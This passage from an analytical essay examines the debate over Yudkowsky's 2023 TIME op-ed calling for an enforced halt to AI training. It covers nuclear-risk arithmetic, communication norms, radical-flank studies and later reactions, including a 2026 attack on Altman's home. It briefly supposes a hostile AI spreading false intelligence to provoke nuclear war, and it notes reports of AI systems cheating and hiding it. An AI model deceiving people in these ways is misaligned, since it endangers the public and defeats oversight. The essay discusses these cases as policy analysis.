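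RobertM's best reply was that the milder measures get some of their strength from the possibility of a strike if they fail. I think this is true of some countries, but much less obviously true of one that can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Denying chips to such a country also has a direct effect, since it can't train a large model without them.

titotal objected on ethical grounds, imagining that Uganda tried to build an AI to cure a disease plaguing the country, and that foreigners with whom it had signed no treaty ordered it to stop and then bombed it. This is a plausible reading of the op-ed, because Yudkowsky was ready to drop his exemption for biology. RobertM thought such a case too unlikely to matter much. He compared a dangerous training run to forcing other people to play Russian roulette, which we would stop even if the player had a good purpose. The comparison works if the world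 broadly agrees that the run has something like a 10% chance of killing everyone. It is weaker if the country's own experts sincerely believe the run is safe, because they would not be knowingly risking other people's lives.

Finally, titotal warned that a hostile AI could exploit the policy by spreading false evidence of hidden clusters, much as false claims about weapons of mass destruction preceded the Iraq war, and so provoke a confrontation between nuclear powers. Daniel_Eth found it very unlikely that an AI able to outwit all of humanity would need a nuclear war to defeat it, and RobertM thought humanity would already be lost by then. Those replies are fairly convincing about superhuman AI, but they don't address the risk that governments will act on false intelligence without any AI involved, as happened in Iraq. Yudkowsky's policy applies if "intelligence says that a country" is building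 a cluster, and Daniel_Eth acknowledged that governments have used false claims about weapons of mass destruction as a pretext for war.

### A comparison of the risks

titotal accepted that the proposal might make sense for Yudkowsky, who thought doom nearly certain, and wrote for readers who thought it much less likely. A simple calculation shows how much depends on that estimate. All the numbers here are illustrative.

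Suppose there is a 25% chance that a nuclear-armed country defies the ban despite the threat of a strike, and a 20% chance that bombing its datacenter starts a nuclear war. The strike policy then adds 0.25 × 0.20, or 5 percentage points, of nuclear risk. If, for simplicity, we treat a nuclear war as being as bad as extinction, the policy is worthwhile only if *p* × *r* is more than 5 percentage points, where *p* is the chance of extinction by AI without the policy and *r* is the share of that chance the policy removes.

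| Chance of extinction without strikes | Net benefit if strikes remove 2% of it | Net benefit if they remove 10% | Net benefit if they remove 50% | Share they must remove to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | −3.0 points | +4.9 points | +44.5 points | about 5% |
| 20% | −4.6 points | −3.0 points | +5.0 points | 25% |
| 5% | −4.9 points | −4.5 points | −2.5 points | 100% |

If strikes remove a tenth of the risk, only the person who puts the risk at 99% should want them. If they remove half, the person at 20% should want them too. On these assumptions, the person at 5% should never want them. If strikes remove only a fiftieth of the risk, even the person at 99% should reject them.

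The result also depends on how bad a nuclear war would be. If one counts it as a tenth as bad as extinction, because many people would probably survive, the shares needed to break even fall to about 0.5%, 2.5% and 10%, and the policy looks much better to people with moderate estimates of the chance of doom.

titotal's other arguments bear on the remaining numbers. If an ultimatum would not reduce the danger from AI at all, then *r* is zero and the policy is a bad one even for Yudkowsky, so titotal conceded more to him than the argument required. The relevant *p* is also the chance of extinction in a world that has already adopted a ban and is spending heavily on safety. Someone who puts doom at 20% today might reasonably put it at 5% in that world. And strikes can only remove the risk from clusters that intelligence agencies find, which will become harder as better algorithms allow smaller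 ones.

A defender of the op-ed argued that a 15% risk of extinction should make people drastically more afraid of AI than of nuclear war. A commenter on the EA Forum asked the defender how likely bombing a Chinese datacenter would be to lead to a large nuclear war, and what share of AI risk the policy would remove. The defender's claim may well be true, but it covers only *p*, the risk of extinction from AI. Neither side seems to have had good evidence for the other two numbers.

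The calculation is also a reason to treat nuclear-armed countries separately, since threatening a country that has neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally adds far less nuclear risk. UriKatz, another commenter on titotal's post, argued that a treaty could forbid ever starting a nuclear war over AI and still be enforceable by other means. Yudkowsky would presumably object that nuclear powers would then conclude they can build what they like.

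### Whether Yudkowsky should have worded it differently

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, explained in *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms* (2023) why people might hear a call for war in a sentence that doesn't contain one. He did not mention the op-ed, but his readers immediately applied the argument to it. Ngo borrowed the distinction between decoupling and contextualising norms from Chris Leong. Under decoupling norms, people judge a claim by itself, and anyone who insists on discussing its implications seems to be changing the subject. Under contextualising norms, people expect a speaker to address the implications, and a speaker who ignores them seems careless or evasive.

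Ngo's example was the claim that, other things being equal, a child's accidental death is worse than the murder of an old person. Philosophers who compare outcomes would not take this as an endorsement of killing old people to prevent accidents, but in other settings listeners might, unless the speaker explicitly ruled it out. Ngo argued that people in policy discussions mostly interpret such claims the second way, so saying one outcome is worse than another can sound like support for causing the lesser evil. Yudkowsky's line that preventing AI extinction is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange" makes this kind of comparison.

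Someone can think that extinction is worse than a war and still refuse to start the war. Ngo gave several possible reasons. The person might have a moral rule against starting wars, or fear that endorsing one war makes others more likely. They might have been given the power to start a war only because people trusted them not to. If many people disagree with them about the facts or have different values, acting alone may also undermine the cooperation everyone relies on. A speaker with such reasons needs to mention them, because saying that extinction is worse than war doesn't convey them.

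Ngo thought people had both bad and good reasons for these norms. Politicians avoid isolated claims partly because opponents can easily attack them. But a dishonest speaker can also use literally true statements to create a stereotype, or "just ask questions" that force opponents to discuss a loaded hypothetical. Ngo therefore saw the extra care as a burden of communicating with that audience, not as dishonesty.

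A commenter replied that most people can't reliably hold two statements and the relationship between them in mind, so they hear "X would imply Y" as "X and Y". The commenter thought this was the real problem, rather than norms. Readers had to already know how deterrence and red lines work to understand Yudkowsky's sentence about nuclear risk, and those who didn't replaced it with a simpler, crazier one. The commenter agreed that a short lecture on international relations would have improved this article, but thought that habitually simplifying would be catastrophic, because nobody can solve alignment without discussing complicated ideas.

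One commenter replied that Yudkowsky could easily have prevented the misreading. The commenter argued that "run some risk" is vague, and that most smart people who spent five minutes looking for the article's most dangerous sentences would have picked the ones about nuclear exchange. Another commenter said that researchers can solve alignment in places suited to complicated discussion and then use simpler language in public.

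I find the rejoinder more persuasive. Two days later, Yudkowsky clarified the passage by inserting "[initiated by the other country]" after "nuclear exchange", which shows how small the fix was. The argument about memory also doesn't apply to the line that ranks preventing extinction above preventing a nuclear exchange, because that line contains no conditional to forget. In his defence, Yudkowsky wrote in April 2026 that TIME had given him only one day to write the piece, and that he had thought he was phrasing the part about airstrikes quite carefully.

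Better wording would not have satisfied everyone. titotal called the nuclear sentence vague, but worked out roughly what Yudkowsky meant and still thought the policy was terrible. Another reader of Ngo's post suspected that much of the hostility came from real disagreement about how far to go to slow AI down. Other critics may have refused to consider what to do if AI would kill everyone, because they were sure it wouldn't.

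Ngo and Mowshowitz both defend the distinction between lawful and unlawful force, and both want to preserve the taboo against violence by individuals. Ngo noted that people discussing international policy can advocate widely supported interventions backed by force without breaking that taboo, though a worldwide halt to AI training did not have wide support in 2023. The two differ mainly about how much to blame the audience. Mowshowitz blamed the nuclear misreading on those who misread or misreported the op-ed, whereas Ngo thought that listeners often have good reason to hear an endorsement when a speaker says only that one disaster is worse than another.

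## How the op-ed's effect has been judged since

Ngo and Mowshowitz disagreed about how readers should have taken the op-ed, but later arguments have mostly been about its effects. Some people think it made a halt to AI development easier to propose, while others think it discredited everyone who worries about extinction. After the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, commentators also blamed warnings of extinction for violence. Very little of the evidence is about the op-ed itself, and most of it concerns AI risk advocacy in general or protest movements unrelated to AI.

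### Whether it widened the debate

Defenders of the op-ed often say that it moved the Overton window, the range of positions that people can hold in public without being dismissed.

The clearest change anyone has linked to the op-ed was in MIRI's strategy. A LessWrong user who later reviewed the piece called it "an important milestone" in how that strategy developed between 2020 and 2024. MIRI's strategy update for 2020 did not mention AI policy. Before the op-ed, Yudkowsky had told people who hoped to solve the problem through policy to first see whether they could ban gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. By January 2024, MIRI's new chief executive was writing that policy work offered "a glimmer of hope", and in 2025 its staff produced the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

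Yudkowsky replied that the reviewer had misunderstood him. He said he had been arguing against people who expected policy to prevent doom, and that he was still not very optimistic about policy, but "there is just nothing else left."

The op-ed probably did not cause this change at MIRI. When Yudkowsky apologised for his earlier remark about nuclear weapons, he explained that he had thought any such policy hopeless until he saw how people responded to his February 2023 interview on the podcast Bankless. If so, he had begun to change his mind before TIME published the op-ed, and the op-ed was a result of that change.

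Nate Soares made a broader case for bluntness in 2025. He had started meeting congressional staff in the summer of 2023, and how they received him was a large part of why he proposed that he and Yudkowsky write *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He thought people who talked to officials only about risks such as AI-assisted bioweapons, and never about superintelligence, were reinforcing the idea that nobody could raise extinction and be taken seriously. His main example was SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Soares would have written it explicitly around extinction. He recalled saying at the time that this would make the bill less likely to pass but improve the public conversation, though he admitted that hindsight might be distorting his memory.

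A critic in the same discussion thought a stricter bill would have been easier to attack. The critic also believed that opinion in Washington had shifted "almost entirely as a result of AI capabilities getting better". Soares partly agreed. He said the conversation changed markedly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its models, but officials had been surprisingly receptive before that. He also thought that stories of AI systems cheating and hiding it did at least as much to persuade people as advances in capability.

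Soares's account of his meetings is better evidence than most because it is firsthand. But he was defending his own approach, and officials who agree to meet someone from MIRI are probably more receptive than other officials. His meetings also began after OpenAI had released GPT-4, the pause letter had appeared, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, had left Google to speak freely about the risks. Soares's account doesn't separate the op-ed's effect from the effects of these events.

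In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky describes one case where his words may have affected a specific proposal. People planning a national ban on new datacenters asked for his opinion, and he told them that a superintelligence could kill Americans just as easily from a datacenter in another country. They later added a restriction on exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules. He was amazed that he might have had any effect. Any influence he had, though, came through a direct conversation three years after the op-ed.

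By autumn 2026, American politicians and executives were making proposals that would have sounded extreme in March 2023. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Reason's November 2026 article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. It has not become law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for legislation that would let the government block risky training. He still opposes a general pause, which leaves him far from Yudkowsky's position.

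There are better explanations for the recent public attention to AI risk than an op-ed from 2023. Nick Lichtenberg of Fortune compared several public warnings by departing AI researchers in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn't?* (2026). When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, his post complaining about its safety culture drew 6.1 million views. Jacob Coxon's post on leaving Anthropic in September 2026 drew more than 100 million within days, and Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Lichtenberg doesn't mention the op-ed. He doubts that Coxon had a better argument, and thinks he benefited from a backlash against datacenters that had become a majority position in February and March 2026. He also suggests an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep repeating it.

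The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) likewise attributed the movement's new opportunity to a recent surge of populist and bipartisan discontent with AI companies. The movement's new allies don't necessarily share its most extreme fears, so some may support restrictions on AI without having moved closer to Yudkowsky's view. The YouGov figures also show no lasting jump in public worry after the op-ed, since concern about extinction by AI was lower in 2024 than in April 2023.

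The op-ed clearly prompted a question about extinction at the White House within a day. Beyond that, people are mostly fitting a story to events after the fact. A later EA Forum essay warned against this. Its author thought a technological shock had moved the AI debate, and that nobody can predict how one statement will change what others feel able to say.

*More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Mowshowitz's post on the reception of the 2025 book, takes a less sceptical view of extreme demands. He wrote that many successful campaigns for massive social change began outside the Overton window, for good causes such as abolishing slavery and for terrible ones such as imposing Communism or Fascism. These examples show that such demands can succeed, but not how often, because few people remember the ones that failed.

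### What experiments say about radical flanks

Days after the op-ed appeared, a commenter on the EA Forum predicted that it would help people with more moderate views. The commenter said the little evidence available suggested that "extreme actions or talk" could raise support for moderate groups. Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect. Radicals can also lower that support if they make the whole movement look unreasonable.

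Simpson, Willer and Feinberg ran the best-known experiments on this for *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), recruiting 1,116 people for one about animal rights and 1,656 for one about climate change. Each participant read about one activist group and then about a moderate group, whose description was always the same. The researchers varied the first group's demands and tactics separately. In the animal rights experiment, the radical demand was to end all human use of animals for food, and the moderate demand was for better conditions on farms. The moderate tactics were marches and teach-ins. The radical tactics were blocking traffic, dousing delivery trucks in blood and, in some cases, advocating violence.

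Participants then rated how much they supported the moderate group:

| The first group's demands and tactics | Support for the moderate animal rights group (7-point scale) | Support for the moderate climate group (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate demands, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate demands, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical demands, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
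| Radical demands, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised average support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 in the first experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the second. Both gains were small but statistically significant. Radical demands had no detectable effect on support for the moderates (*p* = 0.72 and 0.71; the usual threshold for significance is 0.05).

Yudkowsky was radical only in his demands. Writing an article that asks governments to act is a very moderate tactic, so the third row of the table is the closest match to his case. Support in that row is slightly higher than in the first, by 0.22 points and 1.8 points, but differences that small could easily be due to chance. These experiments therefore give little support to the commenter's prediction.

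The results are worse for the radicals themselves. In the animal rights experiment, radical demands cut support for the group that made them from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice the drop that radical tactics caused. If people respond to AI advocacy the same way, the op-ed would have done little to help the pause letter's signatories and would have damaged Yudkowsky's standing.

That inference is shaky, because most participants presumably already knew something about animal rights and climate change, while many of TIME's readers had probably never heard that AI might kill everyone. An extreme demand may do more good when it introduces people to a problem, and Simpson and colleagues did not test that. They also warn that their participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which may have sharpened the contrast between them. Opponents, they add, could reverse the effect by persuading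 the public that the two groups are the same.

Several other studies bear on that warning. *They're going too far* reports an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults in which radical climate activists raised support for a moderate group only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions. *The Radical Flank* reports two experiments with fake newspaper articles. A violent flank raised support for the moderates in one and lowered support for the radicals in the other. Climate Matters' *Study of the month* describes a 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, who found that radicals can strengthen or weaken moderates, and that violence in particular tends to weaken them.

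Most of this work concerns tactics. The op-ed is hard to classify because Yudkowsky demanded that states be ready to use force, and many readers took this as a call for violence. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* counts "inflammatory rhetoric" among extreme tactics and reports three experiments in which such tactics reduced support for the cause. The op-ed may have had the same effect on readers who found its enforcement passage inflammatory, but nobody seems to have tested this experimentally.

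### Whether it cost credibility

Some of the harshest judgments came up in a LessWrong discussion about a similar idea. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed that states deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage rival projects. The threats could escalate to physical attacks on datacenters. One reader particularly liked that the proposal said so openly, and recalled people arguing that Yudkowsky's mention of such attacks was "one of the worst things that anyone has ever done for AI policy".

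The advocates' evidence, as the reader remembered it, was a set of Twitter threads in which opponents mocked Yudkowsky. The reader thought "there clearly was something real here", but believed the advocates had wrongly concluded that nobody could safely mention military force again. If the reader was right, the op-ed may have limited what these advocates were willing to say, whatever its effect on the general public.

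Another participant, who worked in the Washington policy world, did not understand why anyone considered it a gaffe. American security officials had already said that a cyberattack could justify a military response in some circumstances. In Washington, this participant wrote, the real gaffe would be to call something a major national security threat and then rule out military force against it.

A third participant thought Yudkowsky could have done much better with that audience. The op-ed had no ladder of escalation, and it did not explain how countries would reach an agreement or how confident they could be of catching a violator. It barely discussed the benefits of AI that a halt would sacrifice. It also relied on abstract arguments, which most officials have little time to assess, rather than the concrete evidence or expert opinion they want. The participant complained too that Yudkowsky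 had not explained how to track chips or stop people from building dangerous systems with less computing power. That is a little unfair, because Yudkowsky did ask governments to track every GPU and keep lowering the ceiling on training, though he didn't detail how.

Hendrycks and his co-authors had the advantage of writing two years later, at much greater length, for readers who work on deterrence. They also proposed that each state threaten its rivals to protect itself, whereas Yudkowsky wanted a coalition to enforce a ban that covered its own members too. Still, the friendlier reception of their paper suggests that mentioning an attack on a datacenter was not enough by itself to provoke a backlash.

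The third participant worried in 2023 that the op-ed would reflect badly on AI safety as a whole. By 2025 they no longer thought this mattered much, because so many different people had voiced concern about AI that each could say "I'm not like those folks" and present their own view. This fits the Austrian finding about moderates who distance themselves from radicals.

Other readers did lose trust in Yudkowsky. One LessWrong user began to worry about his judgment with the op-ed, which they considered overconfident and likely to polarise people about AI. But this user also remembered it as a call for nuclear strikes on AI centres. When someone objected, the user reread the piece and withdrew that claim, but still thought Yudkowsky was "veering dangerously close" to hoping for war over GPU clusters. Another commenter thought the correction made little difference. If an airstrike provokes nuclear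 retaliation, this commenter wrote, it hardly matters which side launches first, and the proposal was "still entirely deranged". The first user's mistake illustrates Ngo's argument that a speaker in a policy debate has to rule out what listeners will otherwise infer. The second commenter's reaction shows that people could also lose trust in Yudkowsky after reading the op-ed accurately.

A few people tried to find out how outsiders reacted. In 2023, an EA Forum user sent the op-ed to four friends outside the AI field, the effective altruism movement and the San Francisco Bay Area. All four favoured more caution or safeguards. One thought it made sense to slow AI development drastically. Another felt that arguing with the piece would be like an anti-vaxxer arguing with a virologist. The other two found it overwrought or over the top because Yudkowsky had skipped steps in the argument, and one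 of them could not see why an AI would want our atoms.

This is some evidence against the fear that the op-ed would repel every sensible newcomer, but four friends are a tiny sample. The user called them smart and reasonable but conceded that they were "definitely not representative TIME readers". Nobody recorded what they thought beforehand, so they may have favoured safeguards already. There is also nothing in the published summaries about airstrikes or nuclear war, which the critics expected to alienate people.

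In a comment published by the newsletter Human Progress, one hostile reader complained that the op-ed's proposal should have ended Yudkowsky's career but was "largely absorbed into respectable discourse". That is only one person's impression, but Yudkowsky and Soares did repeat the idea in their book two years later. According to Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, they want an international coalition to destroy rogue datacenters, by means that include cyberattacks and sabotage. The op-ed evidently did not stop them from finding a large audience, though it may have lost them some allies.

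### Whether such rhetoric leads to violence

Solana warned in 2023 that words like Yudkowsky's would get someone killed. In April 2026, police arrested a 20-year-old man for allegedly throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Someone matching his description had also made threats outside OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. Two days later, police arrested two more people after a gun was fired near the house, but OpenAI said the shooting was unrelated to Altman.

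According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the first suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public Discord server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for an international halt to AI development. He called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. Mowshowitz's *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* says that none of the messages explicitly called for violence and that the man had no formal role in PauseAI. The group condemned the attack unequivocally.

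The best evidence about the suspect's motive is a passage from the criminal complaint that a LessWrong commenter quoted. He had allegedly written that if he was going to advocate that others kill and commit crimes, "I must lead by example and show that I am fully sincere". Another commenter relayed hearsay that the groups PauseAI and Stop AI had rejected his open interest in violence.

Neither Transformer nor Mowshowitz connects the suspect with the TIME op-ed, and the quoted passage from the complaint doesn't mention it. Mowshowitz guessed that anxiety about Mythos, a powerful new Anthropic model, had provoked the suspect. He also stressed that nobody knew whether PauseAI's rhetoric had influenced the man or whether he had joined because he already held such views.

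Some people blamed warnings of extinction anyway. The policy analyst Shoshana Weissmann wrote that those "promoting the idea of AI ending humanity are contributing to this". Mowshowitz accused a White House official of treating talk about the consequences of superintelligence as incitement. Altman instead pointed to an "incendiary article" about himself, a description he later regretted, and said he had underestimated the power of words.

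Mowshowitz called the attack immoral and said it would have been immoral even if it had worked. He asked people worried about AI to stop calling developers "murderers" or "evil", and to stop saying that the labs had brought violence on themselves, even if they believed it. He thought people who believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone should still say so plainly, because this describes cause and effect without assigning moral blame. The op-ed mostly meets this standard, since Yudkowsky predicted that everyone would die and criticised the labs' plans but did not call anyone a murderer.

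Mowshowitz cited the op-ed as an early case of critics equating a call for government rules with a threat, usually in bad faith, and wrote that this "continues even now". He did not treat it as a cause of the violence. In a post he collected after the attack, one critic told Yudkowsky that his views justified any violence, since he had already discussed nuking other countries to stop superintelligence. Others mocked people worried about AI as cowards for condemning the attack. Yudkowsky thought some of these critics were trying to provoke more violence because it would help their side. The suspect allegedly wanted to prove his sincerity, which makes such taunts look especially reckless, although nothing shows that he had read any.

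In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky accepted that a movement's leaders have some responsibility to ask their followers to behave. He thought the leaders had done so but could not succeed every time, given how common mental illness is. He refused to let the possible reaction of "any madman" decide what people may say about a danger to everyone. He complained that opponents had invented the quotation "bombing datacenters", and thought his actual wording could not suggest "some guy with a truck bomb".

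Yudkowsky also argued that violence hurts the movements that use it, citing statistics on the success of nonviolent campaigns. Several readers doubted the statistics, partly because successful movements tend to hide or excuse their own violence. One reader who had reviewed the research on protests was about 80% confident that violent ones don't work, but only 40% confident that they backfire.

A reader of Mowshowitz's post objected that he had separated cause from blame too neatly, since drunk drivers go to prison for deaths they did not intend but could have foreseen. The comparison has some force because a writer with a large audience can foresee that a few readers will be unstable. But society loses nothing when drunk people stop driving, whereas it could lose an enormous amount if people stopped warning about extinction and the danger was real. The objection is stronger against needlessly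 inflammatory wording, which a writer can remove and still give the warning, and Mowshowitz had asked for much the same thing.
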